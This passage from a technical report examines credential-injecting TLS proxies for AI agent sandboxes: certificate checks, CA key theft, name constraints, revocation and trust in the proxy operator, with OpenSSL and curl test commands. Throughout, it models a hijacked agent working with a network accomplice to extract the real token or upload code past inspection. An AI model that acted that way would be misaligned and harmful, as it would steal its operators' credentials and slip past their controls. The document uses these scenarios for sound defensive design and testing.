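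Many of the other faults could not be seen from the browser, even by a user who inspected the connection. Four appliances that did check certificates still accepted a server certificate with a 512-bit RSA key, which an attacker can break cheaply, and then gave the browser a new certificate with a 2,048-bit key. Most also used TLS 1.2 with the browser even when their own connection to the server used an older version.

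Reporting the faults had little effect. Waked and colleagues could track five of the products over two years because Durumeric had also tested them. Microsoft's product had begun to validate certificates, and Cisco's and Sophos's no longer offered RC4, a broken cipher. WebTitan's product still didn't validate certificates. A newer build of Cisco's product accepted expired intermediate certificates that the previous build had rejected.

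### What has changed since

Almost all of this evidence predates TLS 1.3, which became a standard in August 2018. It dropped RC4, DES and the deliberately weak "export" ciphers that led to many products' low grades. Clients that support TLS 1.3 can also detect an attacker who tries to force an older version.

Interception products made TLS 1.3 harder to introduce. In February 2017, school Chromebooks stopped working when a Blue Coat proxy mishandled the protocol, according to TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*. Bursztein says that proxies and other network devices contributed to the delay in releasing TLS 1.3 in browsers.

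The most recent comparable measurement seems to be Fisher and Valenta's *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, from March 2019. They reported that 18.6% of Cloudflare's connections with a recognisable User-Agent looked intercepted, or 11.3% when unrecognised ones were included. They took the 11.3% as a sign of little change from the earlier 10.9%, but the comparison is loose because the earlier figure covered only selected US networks. They measured how common interception was and did not grade its security again.

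Nobody appears to have published a similar study between 2024 and 2026, so the old grades are poor evidence about the ciphers in today's products. They are better evidence about certificate checking, because TLS 1.3 still lets the client decide whether to trust a certificate, and a new proxy with the latest ciphers can still accept one from anyone.

The studies also compared proxies with browsers, which have security features that other software often lacks. For example, Firefox and Chrome receive their own lists of revoked certificates. Coding agents mostly call APIs through tools such as curl and Python's requests, so interception removes fewer protections from them. A careful proxy can check certificates better than a badly written client does. Durumeric and colleagues cite earlier research that found certificate-checking flaws in software from Amazon and PayPal.

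### Why failing to verify the server is worse here

Suppose an attacker controls the network between the proxy and GitHub, perhaps through a hotel's Wi-Fi or forged DNS answers. When the agent sends a request to open its pull request, the proxy tries to connect to api.github.com but reaches the attacker's server, which presents a certificate the attacker signed. If the proxy doesn't verify the certificate, it completes the handshake, replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends it to the attacker.

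The connection is encrypted, but the attacker's server has the keys. The attacker can forward the request to GitHub and return the genuine response, so the pull request appears as usual. The agent's client reports no error because the proxy gave it a valid leaf certificate.

Without the proxy, the attacker would have got much less:

| Arrangement | What an impostor receives |
|---|---|
| The agent has the real token, and its client verifies the server | No request |
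| The agent has a placeholder, connects directly and doesn't verify | The placeholder |
| The agent has a placeholder, and the proxy verifies the server | No request |
| The agent has a placeholder, and the proxy doesn't verify | The real token |

In the last case, the proxy sends an attacker the token that the operator removed from the sandbox to protect it.

A corporate inspection device with the same fault can also expose passwords and session cookies, but only those the browser sends. An injecting proxy adds a secret that the client never had. Many of these proxies decrypt only connections to hosts that receive such a secret, so almost every connection they fail to verify puts a credential at risk.

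A hijacked agent makes the attack easier to time, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a visit to the right site, as they would with an office employee. An attacker who controls both the agent and the network can have the agent call every service for which the proxy has a secret, one after another, as soon as the impostor server is ready.

Some appliances in the study by Waked and colleagues partly made up for their own weak checks by copying suspicious details of the server's certificate into the one they gave the browser. When the server's certificate had the wrong name, for example, the appliance's certificate had it too, and Firefox blocked the page. An injecting proxy can't rely on the client this way and has to reject the server itself. kz-proxy, for instance, contacts the real server only after the client has accepted the proxy's leaf certificate and sent the request, so the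 client can't reject the connection because of a fault in the server's certificate. The client may also have verification turned off.

### The checks an injecting proxy needs

The results below for the thirteen appliances show which checks developers tend to miss. They are for default settings, except that the researchers turned on verification in Endian's appliance for all the detailed tests.

| Check on the real server's certificate | Result in 2017–18 | Who could get the secret if the proxy omits it? |
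|---|---|---|
| The chain ends at a trusted CA | 4 accepted anything by default; another accepted self-signed certificates | Anyone on the network path |
| The name matches the host in the rule | 4 left a wrong name for the browser to catch | Anyone on the path with a valid certificate for some other site |
| The proxy's own CA did not sign it | 4 accepted their own CA's signature | Anyone on the path who has that CA's private key |
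| The list of CAs is current | All 10 lists included CAs that major browsers or operating systems had rejected | Someone on the path with a false certificate from such a CA |
| The CA was allowed to sign for this name | All 13 failed a test of name constraints | Someone on the path who controls a restricted CA |
| Nobody has revoked the certificate | 10 didn't check | Someone on the path who has stolen the server's private key |

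The first two checks matter most, because a proxy that skips either one is easy to attack. Anyone can generate a self-signed certificate in seconds or get a genuine one for a domain they own. Checking for revocation matters less often, since the attacker must first steal GitHub's private key.

The proxy must finish these checks before it sends any part of the request that contains the secret, and repeat them for every new connection. Two appliances, from UserGate and Trend Micro, cached certificates and did not account for later changes on the server.

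Nothing in the sandbox should be able to override a failed check. The error pages on Trend Micro's appliance and a Sophos appliance let users continue to the site anyway. A hijacked agent would deliberately follow a link that an employee might click by mistake.

varlock has the strictest published rule of the three products compared here. It injects a secret only after it has verified the server against public CAs. It refuses to inject over unencrypted HTTP or into a connection to a server with a self-signed certificate. That prevents the most serious faults in the table, though it also excludes an internal service whose certificate comes from a company's private CA.

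fnox verifies the server's certificate for each request and then replaces the placeholder only if the request matches a rule. It also refuses plain HTTP on hosts with a rule. As an additional safeguard, it looks up the host's addresses, rejects private ones unless the user has allowed them, and connects only to an address that it has checked. This prevents forged DNS answers from sending the secret to a service on the local network. It wouldn't stop an impostor with a public address, so the certificate check is still essential.

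Infisical's proxy verifies certificates normally for HTTPS services. It also rejects requests for `https://` addresses sent without a tunnel, so that clients can't use it to remove the encryption. However, the proxy also adds credentials for internal services that use plain HTTP, although Infisical concludes on the same page that real credentials "always travel encrypted". For these services, the secret crosses the network unencrypted and nothing proves the server's identity. Infisical advises operators to keep these services inside the same trusted network as the proxy.

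Verification only proves that the server owns the name in the rule. If a rule covers too many names, an attacker may be able to register one of them and get a valid certificate for it. fnox's wildcards match a single subdomain label, and its developers advise using wildcards only for domains that the user controls or fully trusts.

These descriptions come from the vendors, and no independent study on the scale of Waked's seems to cover injecting proxies. Operators can run a basic test themselves. Durumeric and colleagues recommend badssl.com, a site with deliberately faulty certificates, for testing corporate devices. An injecting proxy needs one extra step, because it may pass through hosts that have no secret. The client would then reject the bad certificate, and the test would reveal nothing about the proxy. The operator therefore has to assign a worthless secret to the test host. In fnox,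 the configuration could be:

```toml
[secrets]
TEST_KEY = { description = "Worthless value for TLS tests" }

[[proxy.rules]]
secret = "TEST_KEY"
domain = "wrong.host.badssl.com"
header = "authorization"
```

The following commands set the value and make the request:

```sh
fnox set TEST_KEY
fnox proxy run -- sh -c \
  'curl -i -H "Authorization: Bearer $TEST_KEY" https://wrong.host.badssl.com/'
```

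A safe proxy returns an error. A normal page from badssl.com means the proxy accepted a certificate with the wrong name and sent the test value. The same test works with `expired`, `self-signed` and `untrusted-root` in place of `wrong.host`. The test is worth repeating after an update, given what happened with Cisco's newer build.

The proxy should also explain why it refused a connection. In 2017, US-CERT's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* urged organisations to check that their inspection products validate certificates correctly, and warned about products that don't pass errors on. An agent that sees only "bad gateway" may waste time changing its own TLS settings. Adding `verify=False` to its code would not help, because the check failed in the proxy.

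### Weak ciphers and outdated libraries

Weak ciphers are a smaller danger for most agents. An attack on a weak cipher usually works only if both sides of the connection support that cipher. In the 2015 Logjam attack, for example, an attacker on the network path made the server use Diffie–Hellman with a 512-bit prime, which is small enough to work out a secret exponent from the public values, and then the session keys. Fisher and Valenta note that a server that refuses weak settings avoids many of these risks. A large API provider is likely to refuse them, but an old internal server may not.

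An inspection device has to reach almost any website its users want, including badly maintained ones, but an injecting proxy sends secrets only to a short list of services. Its operator can therefore also set a minimum TLS version, requiring TLS 1.3 for each service that supports it and making exceptions by name. The US National Security Agency's *Eliminating Obsolete TLS Protocol Configurations* (2021) urges all network operators, not only those of government systems, to consider removing old TLS versions and ciphers.

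One recommendation from the inspection studies is wrong for agents. Waked and colleagues advised that proxies offer the server the same ciphers as the client, or at least no weak ones, and Blue Coat's product got its A grade by copying the browser's list. Copying works well in an office, where the client is usually an up-to-date browser, but in a sandbox an attacker may control the client. If the proxy copied the client's list, a hijacked agent could offer only weak ciphers, and an accomplice on the network could then decrypt the real token. An injecting proxy should therefore use its own list, whatever the client offers, even if it imitates a browser's handshake to avoid bot detection.

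Outdated software is a more lasting problem. Bursztein points out that interception products lack the automatic updates that browsers have. The TLS library in a proxy is often part of the compiled program, so a fix takes effect only when the developers release a new build and the operator installs it. An operator who updates every package in the sandbox image may still have an old TLS library in the proxy.

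A built-in list of CAs goes out of date in the same way. Untangle's appliance contained 30 expired root certificates and 16 from issuers that browsers or operating systems no longer trusted. It also trusted a test certificate from the 1990s with a 512-bit key. Researchers had shown that an attacker could break a key of that size in under four hours and then impersonate any website to users behind the appliance. kz-proxy also has a built-in list of public CAs, so its users depend on new releases to remove a CA that browsers have rejected.

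Bugs in the TLS library can matter even when it is configured well. Durumeric and colleagues mention a flaw in Avast's antivirus software that let a specially made certificate run code on the user's computer. In an injecting proxy, such a flaw could expose every secret the proxy holds. A proxy that decrypts only connections to hosts it has secrets for reads certificates from fewer servers, which reduces the opportunities for this attack.

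### Post-quantum key exchange

The most recent form of downgrade affects protection against quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could recover the session keys from a recorded elliptic-curve handshake, so someone could store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. Newer clients and servers can add a post-quantum method to the key agreement, which is designed to resist this attack.

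Interception can remove that protection without any visible sign. If the agent's client supports the new method but the proxy's TLS library doesn't offer it to GitHub, the connection that crosses the internet has no post-quantum protection, even though the short connection between the client and the proxy does.

This report leaves open whether common proxy libraries offer it upstream. The answer can depend on the library, its version and the proxy's settings. In describing their TLS interception, varlock and Infisical cover certificate checks but don't mention key exchange.

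An operator can find out by recording the proxy's own ClientHello, which normally lists its key-exchange methods unencrypted. On a Linux host whose outgoing network interface is eth0, this command prints the server names and the methods offered:

```sh
tshark -i eth0 -Y 'tls.handshake.type == 1' -T fields \
  -e tls.handshake.extensions_server_name \
  -e tls.handshake.extensions_supported_group
```

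The code 0x11ec stands for X25519MLKEM768, a widely used key exchange that combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method. If the code appears beside api.github.com on an intercepted connection, the proxy has offered this key exchange, but the connection uses it only if GitHub also selects it.

For an API token, the risk is usually modest, because the token will probably have expired by the time anyone can decrypt the recording. The rest of the request may stay sensitive for much longer, so a company that wants to keep its source code confidential for ten years has more reason to care about post-quantum protection than one concerned only about a token that lasts an hour.

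### When a company's device intercepts the connection again

A developer may run an agent on an office computer whose traffic already passes through a TLS inspection device. The pull request then crosses three TLS connections: client to injecting proxy, proxy to the company's device, and device to GitHub. The device gives the proxy a leaf certificate for api.github.com signed by the company's CA.

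What happens next depends on the CAs that the injecting proxy accepts for its upstream connections:

| Configuration | Does the request work? | Who can read the real token on the way? |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy accepts only public CAs | No | The proxy only |
| The proxy accepts the company's CA for every host | Yes | The proxy and the company's device |
| The proxy accepts the company's CA for chosen hosts | Yes, for those hosts | The proxy and, for those hosts, the company's device |
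| The company's device exempts api.github.com | Yes | The proxy only |

Both varlock, by its published rule, and kz-proxy, with its built-in list, should refuse to inject here. Adding the company's CA to the sandbox won't fix the failure, even though it can look like a missing CA there, because the sandbox's client never receives the company's certificate. Companies normally install their CA on every office computer, so a proxy that reads the host's trust store may accept the connection without anyone having decided that it should.

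If the injecting proxy accepts the company's CA, it can confirm only that it is talking to the company's device, and the device has to check GitHub's certificate. A device like the four that accepted any certificate would send the real token to an impostor even if the injecting proxy had no faults. The device may also store decrypted requests, including the Authorization header, where the company's security staff can read them.

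In its 2019 advisory on TLS inspection, the NSA said that inspection "should only be conducted once within the enterprise network" and advised against sending traffic through a second inspecting proxy. In *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, encouraged administrators to apply the advisory.

Erik Hjelmvik of Netresec, whose company makes an interception tool, generally agreed, but argued that inspecting traffic once isn't always enough. Some inspection products don't let investigators analyse the decrypted traffic with other tools, so a team that suspects an infected computer may need a second proxy. He also found a mistake about HSTS in the same advisory, but it doesn't affect the advice about repeated inspection.

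The NSA was writing about inspection devices, and an injecting proxy has a different job. The company's device can't add the agent's secret, and the proxy doesn't scan for malware, so neither can replace the other. The best compromise is usually for the device to skip inspection for the few hosts that receive secrets. The proxy then verifies GitHub directly, and the device still inspects the agent's other traffic.

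The exemption means a hijacked agent could upload confidential code to GitHub without the company's device inspecting it. The operator can partly make up for this by sending the proxy's own log to the security team.

If the company insists on inspecting those hosts too, the injecting proxy should accept the company's CA only for the hosts that need it. The source code of one Rust proxy, published on Docs.rs, has a custom CA setting for each route, which would allow this. A company with a separate proxy server, such as Infisical's, might instead be able to put its inspection device between the sandbox and the proxy. The device would have to trust the proxy's CA, but it would see only the placeholder, and the proxy would verify GitHub's certificate directly.

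## What could someone do with the proxy's signing key, and how is that limited?

An injecting proxy holds the real secrets and the private key of its certificate authority (CA). A thief can use a copied secret immediately. The CA key lets its holder impersonate any server to any client that trusts the CA, but only if the holder can intercept the client's connection.

### What the key allows

An attacker with the CA key can pose as api.github.com by signing a leaf certificate for it, as the proxy does. The attacker must also redirect the client's traffic to their own server, for example by forging a DNS answer or controlling a Wi-Fi access point.

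Like a server's own private key, the CA key can't decrypt recorded TLS 1.3 traffic, so the attacker has to take part in the connection while it is happening. The damage therefore depends on which clients trust the CA and what route their connections take.

### A key for one short-lived sandbox

If each sandbox has its own CA, an attacker with a stolen key can impersonate servers only to the programs in that sandbox. Their intercepted connections often stay on the host computer, so an outsider has little chance to get between the client and the proxy. Passthrough connections are more exposed because they cross the internet, where an attacker could use the key to pose as a package registry.

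A hijacked agent gains almost nothing from its own sandbox's signing key. It could impersonate servers to programs it already controls, but it would not learn the GitHub token. The token travels only over the proxy's upstream connection, and the signing key doesn't reveal that connection's session keys.

To get the token, the agent would need help from someone who could impersonate GitHub to the proxy. This would work only if the proxy accepted a certificate signed by the sandbox's CA, and a proxy that accepts only public CAs would reject it.

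### A key shared by many sandboxes

21st.dev, a platform for running agents, adds a root certificate that it manages to the operating system's trust store when it builds a sandbox template, according to its *Security & limits*. Every sandbox made from the template therefore trusts that root. Someone with the root's private key could impersonate servers to any of those sandboxes whose traffic they could reach, including those of different customers.

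The attacker still wouldn't receive the injected secrets if the proxy verifies the real servers properly. But 21st.dev's proxy passes through connections to hosts it has no credential for. An attacker with the key who is on the network path to a popular package registry could send malicious packages to many customers' agents, or read what the agents upload.

Nous Research's Hermes shares a CA on a smaller scale, using one on the user's computer for every Docker sandbox it starts. Nous Research warns that if someone steals the CA's key, the placeholders are no longer a meaningful boundary. An impostor with the key would receive the agent's prompts and placeholders but not the real API keys, and the placeholders work only at the proxy. On Linux, however, other containers on Docker's default network can reach that proxy, so an attacker with a container there could use up the user's API quota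 with a stolen placeholder.

### A key that a whole laptop trusts

On macOS, Infisical's local proxy keeps using the root it added to the user's login keychain. nono, an open-source sandbox with a proxy written in Rust, normally creates a new CA for each session. According to nono's source code, the `--trust-proxy-ca` option instead saves the CA in the macOS Keychain and reuses it.

A stolen key is much more dangerous here because the developer's browser and other programs outside the sandbox also trust the CA. As with Superfish, an attacker on the same public Wi-Fi could pose as the developer's bank or email provider and collect real passwords and session cookies.

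An agent with this key might obtain the injected secret with an accomplice's help. The developer's own copy of git, running outside the sandbox, may send the same GitHub token to anyone who can pose as GitHub. The proxy could also send the token to an impostor if it checks GitHub's certificate against the operating system's trust store, because that store now includes the proxy's own CA. Infisical describes its upstream check as normal certificate verification, which leaves unclear whether the local proxy excludes its own root. A proxy that adds its CA to a laptop's trust store should exclude that CA from its upstream checks.

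Infisical's sandbox prevents the agent from reading the directory that contains the key. A user can reopen the directory, but Infisical warns that this would expose both the user's login token and the CA key, "which defeats the whole design". The login token is the quicker way to get the secrets because it can be used to fetch them directly from Infisical. The CA key is mainly a danger to the rest of the laptop. On Linux, Infisical generates a new root CA in memory for each run, which avoids the problem.

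Other products can also copy a root from the laptop's trust store. microsandbox has an option that copies the host's trusted roots into each sandbox, mainly so that programs there work behind a company's inspection device. With that option on, the sandboxes could trust a CA that the developer installed for a different agent tool.

### Destroying the CA with the sandbox

Cloudflare generates a separate CA for each sandbox, and the CA's private key never leaves a helper process outside the sandbox. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes the same approach at Vercel, a cloud hosting company. Vercel's firewall creates the CA when a sandbox needs it and discards it when the sandbox stops.

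Destroying a CA means wiping its private key, so that nobody can steal it later, and removing its certificate from the clients' trust stores, so that any earlier copy of the key is useless. Deleting a sandbox also deletes its trust store, so even a key stolen on the first day can't be used to deceive any client afterwards.

fnox gets a similar result without a disposable machine. It keeps the key in memory, blocks other processes from reading that memory, and sets the trust variables only for the command it starts. The developer's browser never trusts the CA. When the command exits, fnox stops the proxy and deletes the certificate file.

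The designs differ widely in how long a stolen key stays useful:

| Design | Where is the CA key? | Who trusts the CA? | When does a stolen key stop working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | A process outside the sandbox | One sandbox | When the sandbox ends |
| Vercel Sandbox (Tuttle) | The host's firewall | One sandbox | When the sandbox stops |
| fnox | fnox's memory | One command and the programs it starts | When they exit |
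| nono, by default | The proxy's memory | One sandboxed command and the programs it starts | When they exit |
| Condukt, an agent sandbox on Kubernetes | A Kubernetes Secret | One session | When the session ends |
| microsandbox, by default | A file on the host | All sandboxes on the host that use interception | When the user replaces the CA and the sandboxes |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | A file on the host | All Docker sandboxes that Hermes starts with the proxy | When the user replaces the CA and the sandboxes, or after 10 years |
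| Infisical's local proxy on macOS | A file in the home directory | The user's account | When the user removes the root from the keychain |
| 21st.dev | With the provider | All sandboxes made from its templates | When 21st.dev replaces the root and the sandboxes |

Where the key is stored also affects how easily someone can steal it. Condukt mounts the key into a helper container from a Kubernetes Secret, so anyone with permission to read that Secret can copy it. Hermes keeps the key and the certificate in the same directory but mounts only the certificate into the sandbox. An operator who mounted the whole directory could give the agent the key.

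Creating a new CA for each sandbox takes little computing time, since generating an elliptic-curve key pair takes well under a millisecond on current hardware. Most of the added work is delivering the certificate to each sandbox at start-up.

### Root, intermediate and leaf

Infisical limits the danger of its shared proxy's organisation-wide root by storing the root's private key encrypted on Infisical's server, away from the proxy. When the proxy starts, it generates its own key pair, and the server signs a seven-day intermediate certificate for it. The proxy uses the intermediate's key to sign leaf certificates, each valid for one host name for 24 hours.

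| Stolen private key | What the thief can impersonate | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf for api.github.com | api.github.com only | Up to 24 hours |
| Proxy's intermediate | Any server | Up to 7 days for each certificate |
| Organisation's root | Any server | Until clients stop trusting the root |

In each case, the thief can deceive every agent that trusts the organisation's root, including agents that normally use a different proxy. If the theft happens at a random point in the intermediate certificate's seven-day lifetime, the certificate has an average of three and a half days left.

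The limit may be weaker than it looks, because Infisical renews the intermediate certificate automatically and doesn't specify whether the proxy generates a new key each time. If the key stays the same, a thief can keep using the stolen copy with the new certificate, which the proxy sends to every client in the TLS handshake. Restarting the proxy avoids this because the proxy generates a new key pair at start-up.

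Short-lived certificates also don't help while an attacker controls the proxy. The attacker could have the server sign new intermediates, and could read the real secrets from the proxy's memory anyway. The tiers help once the attacker has lost access and has only a copied key.

### Limiting which names the CA can sign for

A CA certificate can contain a name constraint, which lists the server names the CA may issue certificates for. A client that enforces the constraint rejects any leaf certificate the CA issues for a name outside the list, even if the signature is correct.

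According to Ghosh, Tracekit Box limits each sandbox's CA to the hosts that receive secrets. If only api.github.com receives one, someone who steals the key can't use it to impersonate pypi.org, where the agent downloads Python packages. This protects the passthrough connections, where a stolen key would otherwise do the most damage. The limit doesn't interfere with the proxy's work, because the proxy never needs to sign a certificate for a host whose traffic it doesn't decrypt.

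An operator can create a similar CA with OpenSSL. This configuration, saved as `ca.cnf`, allows api.github.com:

```ini
[req]
prompt = no
distinguished_name = subject
x509_extensions = ca

[subject]
CN = Agent proxy

[ca]
subjectKeyIdentifier = hash
basicConstraints = critical, CA:TRUE, pathlen:0
keyUsage = critical, keyCertSign
extendedKeyUsage = serverAuth
nameConstraints = critical, @names

[names]
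permitted;DNS.1 = api.github.com
excluded;IP.1 = 0.0.0.0/0.0.0.0
excluded;IP.2 = 0:0:0:0:0:0:0:0/0:0:0:0:0:0:0:0
```

This command generates the key and a certificate that lasts one day:

```sh
openssl req -x509 -newkey ec -pkeyopt ec_paramgen_curve:P-256 \
  -nodes -days 1 -config ca.cnf -keyout ca.key -out ca.crt
```

A constraint on DNS names doesn't restrict certificates for IP addresses, so without the two `excluded` lines, the CA could still sign for any IP address. The permitted name also covers its subdomains, so this CA could sign for test.api.github.com.

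The list of hosts in a CA's name constraints is fixed when the CA is created. If the user later adds a secret for another host, the proxy needs a new CA and the running programs have to trust it. Name constraints therefore suit a sandbox whose hosts are known in advance, but not a proxy that decrypts traffic to any host. They are also awkward for a platform such as Vercel, where the customer can change the network policy while the sandbox runs.

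### Which clients enforce name constraints on a root

A name constraint protects only clients that enforce it. RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates, requires clients to enforce name constraints in an intermediate certificate. But it lets them use only the name and public key from a trusted root certificate, so they can ignore any name constraints in it.

robalexdev found that Chrome on Linux did this with roots that users had imported. Chrome complied with the standard but differed from other browsers, and even from Chrome on other operating systems. Its developers changed this in a later release.

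| Client | Does it enforce constraints in a trusted root? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes, by default | A security guideline from Tenable gives enforcement as the default; an administrator's policy could turn it off |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes, always since version 128 | Microsoft's policy documentation |
| Firefox | Yes | A Mozilla test with a root limited to example.com |
| Go programs | Yes | Go's own tests put constraints in the root |
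| OpenSSL, which curl, Python and Node.js often use | Yes | Go's tests include a comparison with OpenSSL and mark the cases where it differs |
| Rust programs that use webpki | Yes | A test published by Code Maven checks constraints attached to roots |

The evidence for Go and OpenSSL matters most for coding agents, because most of their command-line tools use one or the other. The difference marked in Go's tests is in how OpenSSL chooses between two possible intermediate certificates. That choice doesn't arise when the proxy's root signs each leaf certificate directly.

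Clients can still make mistakes when enforcing name constraints. According to a Go bug report, Go 1.19 introduced a bug that applied a root's constraint to the root itself and the leaf, but not to the intermediates between them. The bug wouldn't have let a stolen key sign for another host, because Go still checked the leaf. In tests with BetterTLS, a test suite for name constraints, many clients mishandled unusual cases.

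Java is missing from the table, and an operator who relies on name constraints should test each important client anyway. These commands use the CA from the example above to sign a certificate for a forbidden name, start a server with it and connect with curl:

```sh
printf 'subjectAltName=DNS:wrong.test\nauthorityKeyIdentifier=keyid\n' > leaf.ext
openssl req -newkey ec -pkeyopt ec_paramgen_curve:P-256 -nodes \
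  -subj /CN=test -keyout leaf.key -out leaf.csr
openssl x509 -req -in leaf.csr -CA ca.crt -CAkey ca.key -CAcreateserial \
  -days 1 -extfile leaf.ext -out leaf.crt
openssl s_server -accept 8443 -cert leaf.crt -key leaf.key -www &
curl --noproxy '*' --cacert ca.crt \
  --resolve wrong.test:8443:127.0.0.1 https://wrong.test:8443/
```

curl should report a certificate error. Repeating the test with api.github.com in place of wrong.test, after stopping the first server, should succeed. If both connections fail, something other than the name constraint is wrong.

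The operator can also avoid depending on how clients treat roots by creating an unconstrained root, using it to sign one constrained intermediate, and then destroying the root's private key. The proxy signs its leaf certificates with the intermediate's key. Clients trust the root, but the constraint is in the intermediate, where the standard requires them to enforce it.

### The NSA's advice

The NSA's 2019 advisory also covers the CA built into an inspection device. Cooper (2019), in *Managing Risk from TLS Inspection*, quotes its recommendations and adds one of his own. The NSA wants name constraints partly to "prevent impersonation of enterprise services", such as a company's internal payroll site. Here is how the published designs of injecting proxies compare:

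| Recommendation | Which designs follow it? |
|---|---|
| Get the device's CA certificate from an external CA, not a default or self-signed one | Infisical's shared proxy does. nono, Hermes and Infisical's local proxy use self-signed roots. |
| Sign only certificates for TLS server authentication | nono puts no such limit in its CA certificate. The other designs don't specify one. |
| Make clients trust the CA only for that purpose | fnox, nono by default and Infisical's shared proxy come close, because they set TLS trust variables for one command. |
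| Add name constraints | Tracekit Box does (Ghosh). nono does not, and the other designs don't mention them. |
| Prevent the CA from creating further CAs (Cooper's addition) | Infisical's shared proxy does. nono does not. |

The advice against self-signed certificates makes more sense for a company's inspection device than for a sandbox's temporary CA. Cooper objects that a self-signed certificate gives the company no control over the device's identity and key, but a CA that one sandbox trusts for an hour needs little management. Getting its certificate from a parent CA could increase the risk, because the sandbox would have to trust the parent, whose key usually lasts longer and may serve many sandboxes.

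Cooper also doubts that companies can follow the NSA's advice to use an external CA, since public CAs rarely sell certificates that let a customer run its own CA. He recommends using the company's internal CA instead. The NSA may have meant only that the CA should be outside the device, in which case the company's internal CA would qualify.

Restricting the CA to server authentication is easy and doesn't interfere with the proxy's work. A certificate's extended key usage field lists the purposes it can be used for, and many clients, including OpenSSL and Go, apply a CA's list to the certificates below it. Without the restriction, someone who stole the key might also use it to sign client certificates or software, if some program accepted the CA for those purposes. The restriction matters little in a temporary sandbox but more on a laptop, where many kinds of program read the same trust store.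 The `extendedKeyUsage` line in the example above sets it.

Cooper adds the `pathlen:0` setting, which stops a CA from creating other CAs below it. This protects less against a stolen key than his account suggests, because the thief can sign leaf certificates directly. It is more useful if an attacker can trick the proxy into signing a certificate but can't copy its key.

### Why revocation helps little

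A CA can revoke a certificate before it expires, either by publishing a list of revoked certificates or by answering clients' queries through a protocol called OCSP. Revocation doesn't work well for a stolen root key because no higher CA can revoke the root, and a thief with the key could sign a false list or answer. nono's source code describes revocation as "meaningless" for its temporary CA and leaves it out.

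The root above an intermediate like Infisical's could revoke it, but curl on Linux, Python's requests and Node.js don't check for revocation by default. Browsers that send an OCSP query have usually continued when no answer arrives, so an attacker on the network path could get around the check by blocking the query.

Expiry works better because the client only has to compare the certificate's expiry date with its own clock. This requires no network query, and the attacker can't change the date without invalidating the signature. In companies, the expiry date can be far off. Entrust's *TLS Proxy CA certificate profile* gives a proxy's CA certificate a default lifetime of one year, with OCSP as an option, whereas Condukt's and nono's session CAs last 24 hours.

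However, a short expiry date on a root doesn't protect every client. Rust's webpki library keeps only a trusted root's name, public key and constraints, so it ignores the root's expiry date. nono makes its leaf certificates expire with the CA, but a thief can write any date into a leaf. A Rust program that still had nono's root in its trust store could accept a forged certificate days after the root expired. Clients check the dates of intermediate certificates, so Infisical's seven-day limit is more dependable in this respect.

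The reliable response to a stolen root key is to remove the root from every trust store that contains it. On a laptop, the user deletes it from the keychain and restarts any program that may have loaded it. If the root is in a sandbox template, the provider has to rebuild the template and replace all running sandboxes, which still trust the old root. Hermes users have to generate a new CA by hand with OpenSSL because Nous Research has not yet added a command for it.

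## What must be trusted once the proxy can read and change everything?

An attacker who takes over a running proxy can copy the real secrets and the decrypted traffic without needing its CA key. Anyone who deploys an injecting proxy has to trust the program, the people who operate it and whoever can write its instructions.

### What the proxy can do

On a passthrough connection, the proxy can do little more than any other machine on the network path. On a connection it decrypts, it has four powers:

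| Power | Example with the coding agent | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| It holds and uses the real secrets | It can call GitHub with the token at any time | The token's permissions and expiry date |
| It reads everything | Prompts, source code, customer records in test data | Encryption that a program adds to the data itself |
| It changes requests and responses | It can add a file to a commit or alter a command | Hashes and signatures that the recipient checks |
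| It decides which server is genuine | It can send a request for GitHub to another machine | Nothing in the sandbox, where clients see only the proxy's certificate |

The connection to the language model usually reveals the most. With each request, an agent typically sends the conversation so far, including files it has read and the output of commands. A proxy that decrypts only traffic to hosts that need a secret can still read this, because the model's API needs a key too.

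A proxy that can change responses can do more damage than one that can only read them. When a model wants to run a command, it returns a tool call, a structured request that the agent's software carries out. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines this risk in API routers, services that pass an agent's requests to one or more model providers. If the router alters a tool call, the agent executes the altered version. The agent can't tell whether the provider's response was changed, because TLS protects only the agent's connection to the router.

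A sandbox keeps an altered command away from the rest of the developer's computer, but the command could still plant a backdoor in the code, and the developer might merge the backdoor along with the agent's fix. A package manager may catch an altered download by its hash, but model providers don't normally sign their answers in a way an agent could check.

### When the operator is dishonest

A proxy's operator can deliberately use all four powers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' measurement of 428 commodity routers. Nine of them (2.1%) injected malicious tool calls, and 18 (4.2%) abused credentials that passed through them. Two adapted their behaviour to evade detection.

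Developers choose those routers from a public market, so the percentages are weak evidence about a proxy that a company runs for itself. They do show that some operators use their access.

A developer can also send traffic through the wrong proxy by accident. Infisical lets a project's configuration file set most options, but not the proxy's address. Developers usually commit that file to the repository, so if it could set the address, anyone able to change the file could redirect every agent's traffic to their own host. That host would at least receive the agent's Infisical token, which is sent with each request.

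*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to keep a program's memory hidden even from the machine's owner. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running, for the client to check before it sends anything. An injecting proxy could use the same protection against a dishonest operator. That protection wouldn't help if the approved program had a bug or accepted a bad instruction.

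### When someone breaks into the proxy

The best-documented break-ins involve LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives programs one address for many model providers and stores the providers' keys. Clients connect to LiteLLM under its own name, so it doesn't have to impersonate another server. But like an injecting proxy, it holds real keys and handles decrypted requests.

In April 2026, LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. The gateway put the caller's key directly into the text of a database query, so a caller could send database commands in place of a key. An attacker needed no valid account because the attack took place during the key check.

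Attackers tried to exploit an SQL injection flaw in the LiteLLM gateway about 36 hours after it appeared in a public database, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM Exposes Risk of Secret and Key* (2026). VPN Central's *Critical LiteLLM SQL injection flaw is already being exploited in the wild* reports that they targeted three tables that can hold the gateway's own keys and configuration and the model providers' keys. OffSeq's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* found no confirmed misuse of the credentials taken.

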